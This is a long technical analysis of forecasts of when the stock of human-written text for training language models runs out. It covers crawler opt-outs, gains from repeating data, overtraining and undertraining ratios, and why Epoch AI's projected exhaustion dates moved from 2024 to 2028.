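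Cloudflare planned to block training crawlers by default on pages with ads for all new domains from 15 September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. It enforces this block on its own network, so recognised crawlers can't simply ignore it.

AI developers can ignore robots.txt. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* cites figures from the analytics firm TollBit showing that 30% of page requests by AI bots in the last quarter of 2025 went against a site's robots.txt. These include requests from bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question, so the figure doesn't measure how often developers collect training text from sites that object. A new block also doesn't remove the copies developers already have.

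The *Apertus* team applied opt-outs retroactively, removing a site's pages from every crawl since 2013 if the site had blocked popular AI crawlers. This removed a larger share of the English text than of the text in other languages. Such losses may not matter much for performance so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found no significant performance gap between models trained with and without text from sites that had opted out, although the experiments used small models and academic budgets.

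Epoch AI has replied to the copyright objection by arguing that the stock is unlikely to shrink much, even if courts decide that training on published text requires permission. Individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work, and many can't afford a lawsuit. Large publishers can sue, but they can also sell licences, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media have done with OpenAI.

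The measured loss of 5% to 7% of tokens to blocking supports this reply on quantity, because it is small next to a sixteenfold interval. The reply is weaker on quality, and Epoch AI conceded that restrictions could most affect books and reputable news. Longpre and colleagues found that, in the sites that contributed the most text, nearly 45% of news tokens were completely blocked in April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found, in Lawenda's summary, that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who respects every block would therefore lose more good text than the total suggests, and the 10% to 40% range for usable text does not account for that.

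## How repeated use of the same text enlarges the stock

A developer can train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues counted each text only once in 2022, but in their 2024 paper they multiplied the usable text by up to 5 to account for this repetition.

Repeats make up about two thirds of the published effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. Before the multiplier is applied, the middle of the estimated range for usable text is about 100 trillion tokens on a logarithmic scale.

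### The experiments behind the multiplier

The multiplier comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They always repeated the whole dataset, shuffled it after each epoch, and measured loss on text the models had not seen.

One set of experiments held compute and model size constant and replaced fresh text with repeats. The largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, processed 178 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher with four passes over 44 billion distinct tokens than with one pass over 178 billion. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, models with 4.2 billion parameters scored about the same with up to four passes, but their scores began to drop with more. In some runs with 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through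 training.

To put a number on the value of repeats, the researchers assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up these values gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats, one less than the number of epochs. D′ is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful. R\* is a constant that sets how slowly repeats lose their value. The researchers fitted it to 182 of their runs and got 15.39, so each repeat is worth about 94% of the previous one.

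For a dataset of 100 trillion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed (trillion) | Effective data (trillion tokens) | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 4 | 400 | 373 | 85% |
| 6 | 600 | 527 | 75% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,058 | 39% |
| No limit | – | 1,639 | approaches 0% |

Repeating text for four epochs therefore loses little, since 400 trillion processed tokens are equivalent to 373 trillion fresh ones. Over 16 epochs, a third of the compute is wasted by the same measure. However many times a developer repeats the text, the effective data never exceed about 16.4 times the original amount (1 + R\*).

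The limit is much less certain than the value for four epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted several versions of the formula to the same 182 runs. The published version also discounts parameters beyond the number that is optimal for the distinct text, because very large models gain little from a small dataset. Dropping this second discount changes the constant for repeats to 2.9. Using the exact geometric series instead of the approximation, for both text and parameters, makes each repeat lose only about 1% of its value. The multipliers that follow from these fits are:

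| Version of the formula | Share of variation explained | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount for repeated text only | 74% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Published version | 78% | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Exact geometric series | 81% | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 |

The version with the limit of 96 fits slightly better than the published one, which the researchers preferred because it is easier to interpret. The runs don't determine the limit well. The researchers also left out most runs in which too many epochs had made the model worse, because their formula can represent the benefit levelling off but not a decline. They argued that a developer can avoid the damage by stopping training earlier.

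### The cap of 5

Villalobos and colleagues concluded from these results that repetition could multiply the stock by 3 to 15. This range may come from two of the fitted constants, 2.9 and 15.4. The researchers then capped the multiplier at 5 because developers typically trained for only one to four epochs.

The summary page gives the multiplier as 2 to 5. Multiplying 102 trillion usable tokens by the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, about 3.2, gives an effective stock of about 320 trillion. A range of 3 to 5 would give about 395 trillion. The headline figure of 300 trillion is closer to the first result.

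The cap of 5 on the multiplier is a guess about how much text will be repeated in practice. According to the formula, reaching a multiplier of 5 takes 5.6 epochs, and one more pass would still be worth over 70% as much as a pass over fresh text. The experiments show no abrupt change at that point.

It is also a guess based on a period when developers had little reason to repeat text because they could get more, while the forecast concerns a time when they can't. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) proposed a formula that includes the cost of data and found that the best choice shifts towards smaller datasets and more epochs as data become more expensive. Developers have sometimes repeated text when they had little of the kind they wanted. Galactica, a model for scientific text, was trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated that its developers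 should have made it a third of the size, with 40 billion parameters, and trained it for almost 13 epochs.

The best argument for a low cap is that nobody has tested heavy repetition at the forecast scale. The largest run by Muennighoff and colleagues took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Compared with that run, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took roughly a thousand times as much compute, and the run Villalobos and colleagues expect in 2028 would take about five million times as much.

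The forecast may also be wrong to multiply the usable share of text by the gain from repetition as if the two were independent, since a stricter filter leaves less text and makes more repetition necessary. However, when Muennighoff and colleagues kept the 25% of a dataset that a language model predicted best and trained on it almost twice, performance on the language tasks improved. Selecting text strictly and then repeating it can therefore work well, at least for two passes.

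### Newer measurements of a repeated token's value

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on text from Common Crawl, for 1 to 16 epochs and with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter. They also trained each model size on different amounts of fresh text for a single epoch, so they could look up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run, without relying on a formula like the one above.

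A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. After that, the value fell, and it fell fastest for models with few training tokens per parameter. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as fresh ones was approximately

R_c = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, including repeats. The result is 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. With 5.5 epochs, the 4.5 repeats count at half value, so the stock is multiplied by 1 + 4.5/2, or about 3.3. The formula from 2023 gives a multiplier of 4.9 for the same number of epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, the multiplier is 5.8 with repeats at half value and 8.1 with the 2023 formula.

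The new multipliers are therefore about a third lower. Chai and Xiong also estimated how best to spend additional compute when the amount of distinct text is fixed. Loss stopped improving close to R_c, whether they added parameters or epochs. Models trained this way do seem to have a technical limit near the cap of 5, although Villalobos and colleagues chose that cap for a different reason.

The effective-data formula also cannot represent harm from repetition. In about a quarter of the repeated runs with a direct comparison, the model ended up worse than after a single pass over the same text. Most of these runs had many epochs and little distinct text for the size of the model.

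The best number of epochs depends on how much distinct text a model has relative to its size. On 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When distinct text grew in proportion to model size, the best number stayed at around 4. If models keep getting larger after the exhaustion date while the stock hardly grows, the best number may fall with each new model, so a constant multiplier would be too high.

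A single multiplier also hides differences between kinds of text. When Chai and Xiong trained small models separately on seven sources, heavy repetition hurt performance most on computer code. After 16 epochs, the loss on code had risen well above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen at all. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row was also far worse than going through the whole dataset before starting again.

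### Getting more out of a fixed dataset

Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay. Weight decay is a form of regularization that keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text instead of learning general patterns. Memorisation is the main danger of repetition, so their results may understate what a developer could achieve by repeating text.

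In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for this kind of overfitting to the usual loss formula. Strong weight decay (1.0) reduced the penalty by about 70%. Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition grows almost in proportion to the number of extra epochs. If both results hold together, strong weight decay would allow about three times as many extra epochs for the same penalty.

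Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to as much as 3.2 fixed this, and larger models were then consistently better.

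They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. The models differ in their random starting points and in the order in which they see the text, so they learn somewhat different things from it. The gains below are the factors by which the standard recipe would need more text to reach the same loss:

| Recipe | Gain with the best models trained | Extrapolated gain with unlimited compute |
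| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The standard recipe in this comparison already included repetition, with the number of epochs tuned for the best result, so the gains come on top of the repetition multiplier. A forecaster who accepted them in full could multiply the effective stock by a further factor of 2 to 5.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found gains of similar size. Their fitted curves suggest that the gains would persist with more text, but the stock in the forecast is tens of thousands of times larger than their largest dataset.

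The bigger obstacle is compute. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model had seven parameters for every distinct token, about 140 times the compute-optimal ratio, and made eight passes over the text. A run with the same proportions on 100 trillion tokens would need 700 trillion parameters and 3.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much compute as the run projected for 2028. Their smaller model, with 300 million parameters, would still need almost 30 times as much compute as the 2028 run if scaled up the same way. An ensemble multiplies the compute further because a developer has to train every member. By 2028, developers applying these methods to the full stock could probably get only part of the measured gain.

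Repetition and ensembling may be useful much sooner for kinds of text that are scarce. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing 3-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained repeatedly on this text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but that overstates what repetition and ensembling contributed, because the model trained on the full dataset used the original training settings. Changing one of those settings, the batch size, had already raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

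A developer can avoid running a whole ensemble every time someone uses the model by training a single model on text the ensemble generates. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original 200 million tokens and new text from an ensemble of eight models. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. This use of synthetic data needs no additional human text, and it shows that the forecasts' separation between repeated and synthetic text is partly artificial.

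The best way to train on repeated text is still unsettled. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises earlier recommendations, including those of Lovelace and colleagues, for using the same training settings at every scale. Better-tuned settings could change the recommended number of epochs again.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model typically learns to fill in tokens hidden at random. Because different tokens are hidden on each pass, it may be able to keep learning from the same text for more passes than an autoregressive model can.

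*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares diffusion and autoregressive models using the effective-data formula from Muennighoff and colleagues. Diffusion models did better when text was limited. Large diffusion models have not yet relied on this advantage. For example, LLaDA MoE v2's developers describe repeating only a small part of its data.

The 2024 forecast would hardly change even if models tolerated repetition much better, as long as developers stopped after five or six epochs. Doubling R\* would raise the limit from about 16 to 32 times the original text, but at 5.6 epochs it would raise the multiplier only from 5.0 to 5.3. The forecast would change much more if developers trained for 16 epochs, because the multiplier would exceed 10 even with R\* unchanged.

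## How the ratio of data to model size changes the forecast

The headline date of 2028 assumes that developers train the largest models on about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who use more tokens per parameter will use up the stock of text sooner. Using fewer tokens per parameter becomes attractive after the stock has run out, because models can then keep improving for a while without more text.

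Even for a developer who only wants the lowest training loss, 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the rule still holds under the changes it tested to the original analysis. However, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40 for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. At the historical growth rate of datasets, a ratio of 4 would postpone the exhaustion date by about 11 months, and a ratio of 40 would bring it forward by about 5 months. The compute-based projection uses a fixed ratio of 20, so the published interval doesn't include this uncertainty.

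### Overtraining

Suppose a developer trains on k times the compute-optimal ratio, or 20k tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/(20k) into C = 6ND gives

D = √(20kC/6)

For the same compute, the run uses √k times more text and produces a model √k times smaller. A run uses up a stock of S tokens when its compute reaches

C = 6S²/(20k)

This is k times less than at the compute-optimal ratio. For a stock of 300 trillion tokens, the results are:

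| Ratio relative to compute-optimal | Tokens per parameter | Text used at the same compute | Compute that uses up the stock (FLOP) | Published date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 1 × | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.2 × | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2027 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 10 × | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2025 |

The dates come from Villalobos and colleagues, and simple arithmetic gives similar ones. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a 2.2-fold increase takes 11 months and a tenfold increase takes two years and eight months. The earlier dates rely on the compute-based projection alone, because the historical projection doesn't use a ratio of data to model size.

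For fivefold overtraining, Villalobos and colleagues give about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is an eighth of their compute-optimal figure rather than the fifth expected if both cases used the same stock of text. By the formula, the overtrained figure corresponds to 316 trillion tokens and the compute-optimal figure to 408 trillion, so the curves for data use and available text probably cross at a different stock size in each case.

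Moderate overtraining requires little extra compute. Under the loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model trained on five times the optimal ratio needs about 25% more training compute to match a compute-optimal model, but it is half the size and so takes half as much compute to run. Overtraining therefore saves compute overall if running the larger model would have taken more than about half as much compute as training it. At 100 times the optimal ratio, the model is less than a quarter of the size but needs 5.4 times the training compute, so it saves compute overall only if it is used very heavily.

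### The profit model

To estimate how far developers would go, Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a company that sells access to a language model:

maximise I(P − 2N) − 6ND

subject to 6ND + 2NI = C₀

where I = I₀ × L^(−r) × P^(−h)

I is the number of tokens the company generates for its customers, and P is the price per token, in units that make it comparable to the cost of compute. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so I(P − 2N) is the revenue left after paying to run the model. The company also pays 6ND for training. C₀ is its total compute budget for training and running the model, and I₀ is a constant that sets the overall level of demand.

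The last equation describes demand. L is the reducible loss, which consists of the loss formula's two penalties without the constant E. When the reducible loss falls by 1%, demand rises by about r%. When the price rises by 1%, demand falls by about h%. The researchers chose values of h above 1, so that customers spend less in total when the price goes up. They set r to at least 7, because otherwise a larger training run would not bring in enough extra demand to raise profits. Three combinations gave very different results:

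| r | h | Most profitable training ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1.1 | close to compute-optimal |
| 7 | 2 | about 5 times compute-optimal |
| 10 | 2.4 | rises with compute, about 100 times compute-optimal at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The values of r and h are illustrative and don't come from sales data. The researchers called fivefold overtraining a reasonable choice but said the actual degree is hard to predict. They also ignored the cost of collecting text, which would make overtraining less attractive as text became scarce.

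The hundredfold result is hard to reproduce. Because the budget constraint fixes total costs at C₀, maximising profit is the same as maximising revenue. Solving the demand equation for the price shows that revenue is proportional to

(I^(h−1) × L^(−r))^(1/h)

Maximising this gives roughly tenfold overtraining for any budget, whether r = 7 and h = 2 or r = 10 and h = 2.4. The published calculation probably included a condition missing from the printed equations.

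### Why the headline assumes compute-optimal training

Villalobos and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping the compute-optimal ratio in their headline forecast. They were mainly interested in the most capable models, and compute-optimal training produces the most capable model for a given training budget. They also observed that developers usually overtrain small models much more than large ones, because overtraining a model near the limit of available compute is expensive.

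Meta's Llama 3 family fits the second reason. All three versions were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. That gave the version with 8 billion parameters close to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio, the one with 70 billion about 10 times, and the later one with 405 billion about twice. Meta could therefore overtrain its small models on the text it had collected for the large one, without needing a larger dataset. A high ratio in a small model is weak evidence of the exhaustion date, which depends on the largest dataset. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an extreme case, with 5 trillion tokens of pretraining for about 0.9 billion parameters, or some 5,700 tokens per parameter. Its dataset is still only a third the size of Llama 3's.

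The forecast for hundredfold overtraining has already proved wrong for developers who disclose how much training data they use. The largest total disclosed in 2025 was Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the estimated stock.

### Ratios in recent models

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*. For the 2026 models, the ratio is the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters, both as disclosed by the developer.

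| Model | Date | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 438 | 438 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 38 | 713 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 21 | 673 |

The two columns differ for sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models. These contain many groups of parameters, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is almost exactly compute-optimal when all its parameters are counted, but has 34 times the usual ratio of data to parameters when only the active ones are.

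Active parameters determine the training compute, but the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is higher for sparse models than for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the ratio of 20 on dense models. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that, for a fixed compute budget, a model with more experts should have fewer active parameters and train on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same shift towards fewer active parameters, and a lower loss, at all five compute budgets it examined.

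Some apparent overtraining is therefore the best way to train a sparse model. This weakens the case for using a ratio of 20 in the headline forecast, because a developer who cares only about capability would now use more text per active parameter. If the optimal ratio for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro were 34 times the dense ratio, a compute-optimal run would use almost six times as much text as the forecast assumes, and text would run out about two years earlier. None of these results establishes that the optimal ratio is that high.

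The ratio has also been rising. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025), training tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and recent models had about 20 times the compute-optimal ratio. Part of the increase comes from a low starting point, since BLOOM and GLM-130B, two large models from 2022, had only two or three tokens per parameter.

A constant degree of overtraining moves the demand curve up once, but a rising degree makes it steeper. If compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Kim and colleagues use for pretraining, and the ratio of data to model size grows 3.1-fold a year, datasets grow by √(4 × 3.1), or about 3.5-fold, a year. That would bring the exhaustion date forward by more than a year. However, the largest disclosed datasets have not grown since April 2025, so their developers are not currently on this path.

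### Undertraining

A developer that overtrains can still improve its models after the text runs out by making them larger. Suppose a developer overtrains fivefold and runs out of text at 300 trillion tokens, using 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It can then train a model five times larger on the same text, which lowers the ratio to 20 tokens per parameter and raises training compute to 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A developer that had never overtrained would run out of text at that same level of compute. Overtraining therefore brings the exhaustion date forward, but it doesn't lower the amount of compute at which a shortage of text starts to hold back the most capable models.

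Beyond that point, a larger model is undertrained. Villalobos and colleagues calculated how much progress larger models could still bring with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens. This calculation doesn't change the exhaustion date, since the whole stock is already in use.

With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the reducible loss is

L = 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For D = 300 trillion, the second term is 0.0106, and the total cannot fall below that however large the model is. A compute-optimal model has 15 trillion parameters, which makes the first term 0.0126 and the total 0.0232. The last column of the table gives the equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer with unlimited text would have to increase compute to reach the same loss at 20 tokens per parameter.

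| Model size relative to compute-optimal | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Equivalent gain in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 0.0232 | 1 × |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 0.0162 | 7 × |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.7 × 10³⁰ | 0.0131 | 25 × |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2.7 × 10³¹ | 0.0117 | 46 × |
| No limit | approaches 0 | – | 0.0106 | 83 × |

The first tenfold increase in compute helps about as much as a sevenfold increase would with unlimited text. The second helps as much as a 3.3-fold increase would, and the third helps less than a twofold increase would.

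The limit of 83 agrees with the published gain of up to two orders of magnitude. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this gain requires two to three orders of magnitude more compute, but in the table that much compute gives only a 25- to 46-fold gain. They expected the gain to sustain progress, at a decreasing rate, for three to six years before a final plateau. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will take about three to five years to increase by two to three orders of magnitude, and longer if growth slows.

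### How far the calculation can be trusted

The experiments behind the formula used models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The stock in the forecast is 600 times the size of the largest dataset used. A model 100 times the compute-optimal size would have 1,500 trillion parameters, almost 100,000 times as many as the largest model tested.

The formula also fits undertrained models badly. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because some had a loss up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. They didn't know why. In the scenario with 300 trillion tokens, the ratio of tokens to parameters falls below 0.4 once the model is more than 50 times the compute-optimal size, so most of the published range of extra compute involves ratios at which the formula fits badly.

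With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues got from all 245 runs, including those five small ones, the limit on the gain rises from 83-fold to nearly 5,000-fold. The estimate of two orders of magnitude therefore depends heavily on whether the five runs are included. The higher limit is too uncertain to justify optimism, because the standard error of one of those constants, the numerator of the data term, is about five times its value.

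Newer experiments suggest that the formula has the wrong shape. Because it adds a term for model size to a term for data, extra text should lower the loss by the same amount for every model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and found that larger models lost more from having less text. They proposed a formula that links the two effects:

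L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of distinct tokens, and ρ sets how sharply the scarcer of the two inputs, parameters or text, limits the model. The formulas were fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, then used to predict the loss with 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 with the new formula and 0.031 with the additive one.

If the same holds at the scale of the forecast, enlarging a model on a fixed dataset helps less than the table implies. This is very uncertain, because 300 trillion tokens is 750,000 times the largest dataset in these experiments. *Skaling* (2026) also compares an additive formula with one that links model size and data. On one full set of runs, the additive formula's error in extrapolating to larger models was about three times that of the linked formula, but the two performed about equally badly on the most distant predictions.

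Kim and colleagues tested undertraining directly, though only on 200 million tokens. With strong weight decay, the loss was approximately

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. Making a model ten times larger removed about 90% of the penalty for limited size, compared with 55% in the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues. Most of the benefit might then arrive with one extra order of magnitude of compute, and the plateau would come sooner. The plateau also depends on the training method. An ensemble of models with 300 million parameters each approached a loss of 3.27, lower than any single model could reach according to the fit. Xu and colleagues lowered the loss by also training on copies of the text with some tokens hidden, which was worth about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

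A lower loss may not improve every ability equally. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that performance on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per parameter and fell when the ratio was too low, while performance on tasks that rely on memorised facts improved with more parameters. Models trained on too little data for their size might therefore keep improving at recalling facts while their reasoning stagnates or declines.

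Very large models also take a lot of compute to run. A dense model with 1,500 trillion parameters would need about 30,000 times as much compute per generated token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A sparse model would need less, but *Optimal Sparsity* recommends denser models when text is limited, to preserve reasoning ability.

The profit model suggests that companies would stop enlarging their models long before the plateau. When training takes only a small part of the budget, making the model 1% larger reduces the number of tokens the company can generate by about 1%. With r = 7 and h = 2, this outweighs the benefit of a lower loss once the model is about five times the compute-optimal size. At that size, undertraining would be equivalent to only a fourfold increase in compute. A company could go further by using a very large model mainly to train smaller ones, as Kim and colleagues did with their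 ensemble, so customers wouldn't have to pay for running the large one.

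## Which assumptions moved the projected dates

Epoch AI's median exhaustion date for high-quality text moved from 2024 in its first paper to 2028 in its second. Its estimate of the usable stock grew about thirtyfold between the papers, but this delayed the date by only about four years because demand grows exponentially.

### Converting a larger stock into years

Suppose the largest dataset holds D₀ tokens today and grows by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, the historical rate in the 2024 paper. After t years it holds D₀ × 10^(0.38t) tokens. It equals a stock of S tokens when

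t = log₁₀(S/D₀)/0.38

Making the stock m times larger lengthens this time by

delay = log₁₀(m)/0.38 years

The delay depends only on m, the factor by which the stock of text is multiplied. Doubling the stock delays the date by about nine and a half months, whether it grows from 10 trillion to 20 trillion tokens or from 1,000 trillion to 2,000 trillion. If developers instead use m times as much text at every point in time, the date moves earlier by the same amount.

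A second version of the rule starts from compute. At the compute-optimal ratio, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so datasets double every year if compute grows fourfold. Then

delay = log₂(m) years

Villalobos and colleagues make the first kind of conversion in a footnote, where they divide 0.4 orders of magnitude of stock by growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude per year to get about a year. Epoch AI has published the resulting shift in the date for only a few assumptions. All the other delays come from applying this rule to Epoch AI's inputs.

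The second version can be checked against Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which puts the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens, some 30 times the largest known dataset of the time. Training on all of it would also take 30 times more parameters, and so 900 times more compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, Epoch AI expected developers to reach that scale in about five years. The rule gives log₂(30), or 4.9 years. If datasets instead grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, it would take 3.9 years.

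Epoch AI has published several growth rates, including a factor of 2.7 a year for frontier language models in *AI in 2030*. The table shows how many years a larger stock of text adds to the projected date at each rate.

| Yearly growth in demand | Where the rate comes from | Stock × 2 | Stock × 10 | Stock × 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 × | 2022 paper | 1.3 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 2 × | Compute growing fourfold a year | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
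| 2.4 × | 2024 paper | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 2.7 × | *AI in 2030* | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 3.7 × | Epoch AI's online database | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

At the second and third of these rates, a stock ten times larger would last about three years longer. The size of the stock matters much more when growth is slower. In the 2022 paper, image datasets doubled only every 41.5 months, so ten times more images would have delayed their exhaustion by eleven and a half years.

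The rule treats the stock as fixed. If the stock grows by 10% a year, the most that Villalobos and colleagues assume, a tenfold increase delays the projected date by 3.0 years instead of 2.6. The assumption of steady growth in demand is more of a problem, since the largest disclosed datasets have not grown since April 2025. If growth of 2.4-fold a year resumed in June 2026 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, the largest datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2028. The same calculation starting from 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 gives May 2028.

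### From 2024 to 2028

The 2022 estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens, and the 2024 estimate of the effective stock was about 300 trillion. At the 2024 growth rate, a stock 30 times as large takes 3.9 more years to use up. Adding 3.9 years to the 2022 paper's two median dates for running out of high-quality text, 2024.1 and 2024.5, gives 2028.0 and 2028.4, close to the new median of 2028.

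Villalobos and colleagues attribute the larger stock to filtered web text and repetition, and give a multiplier for each.

| Cause | Multiplier | Delay in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered web text | 5 | 1.8 |
| Repetition | 2 to 5 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Both causes together | 10 to 25 | 2.6 to 3.7 |
| Left unexplained | 1.2 to 3 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Total | 30 | 3.9 |

The two causes therefore leave between two and fifteen months of the change unexplained, probably because the multiplier for web text is too low. Before counting repetition, the 2024 estimate of usable text is about 100 trillion tokens, ten times the 2022 figure. A tenfold increase delays the date by 2.6 years. Repetition then has to supply only the remaining factor of three, which adds 1.3 years and accounts for the rest of the change. On this reading, about two thirds of the delay came from a new view of which text is good enough.

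Some of that tenfold increase may reflect language coverage rather than quality. In their 2022 blog post, Villalobos and colleagues describe the stock as English-language text, while the 2024 estimate covers pages in every language. English accounts for about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, so counting other languages could by itself roughly double the stock, which would delay the projected date by eleven months. The effect was probably smaller, because several of the 2022 inputs, such as the number of tweets, were worldwide totals.

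The close match between 3.9 years and the published shift hides a large change on the demand side. The 2022 paper started from 2 trillion words, or 2.5 trillion tokens, in October 2022 and had datasets growing 1.7-fold a year. The 2024 paper started from 10 trillion tokens and had them growing 2.4-fold. Combining each demand curve with each stock gives four dates:

| Demand curve | Stock of 10 trillion tokens | Stock of 300 trillion tokens |
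| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | June 2025 | November 2031 |
| 2024 | Mid-2024 | May 2028 |

With the old demand curve, the larger stock would have lasted until late 2031. The new curve moved that date three and a half years earlier. When the 2024 paper appeared, Llama 3 had already been trained on more data than the old curve projected.

The first date in the table is about a year later than the published 2022 medians, and the main inputs of the 2022 paper don't explain the gap. The rule reproduces differences between dates better than the dates themselves, because an error in the starting point affects both dates equally and cancels out of the difference.

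### The spread within the 2022 forecast

The 2022 paper had already shown how much depends on what counts as usable text. It combined two stocks with two demand curves, which gave these published medians:

| Stock | Historical projection | Compute-based projection | Difference in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-quality text | 2024.5 | 2024.1 | 0.4 |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 | 2040.5 | 8.1 |
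| Difference in years | 7.9 | 16.4 | |

Switching from high-quality to low-quality text moved the median projected date by 8 or 16 years, depending on the demand curve. Changing the demand curve moved it by less than five months for high-quality text and by 8 years for low-quality text. The definition of usable text therefore mattered more overall.

The low-quality stock was about 82 times the size of the high-quality stock, 741 trillion words against 9 trillion. At the 2022 growth rate, the rule gives a difference of 8.4 years, close to the 7.9 years in the historical column. The rule fails in the compute-based column, where the published difference is 16.4 years and even yearly doubling would give only 6.4. The 2022 forecast assumes that compute grows more slowly as spending approaches its limits, so each doubling of the dataset takes longer than the last. For dates well after 2030, a larger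 stock can therefore add much more time than the rule suggests.

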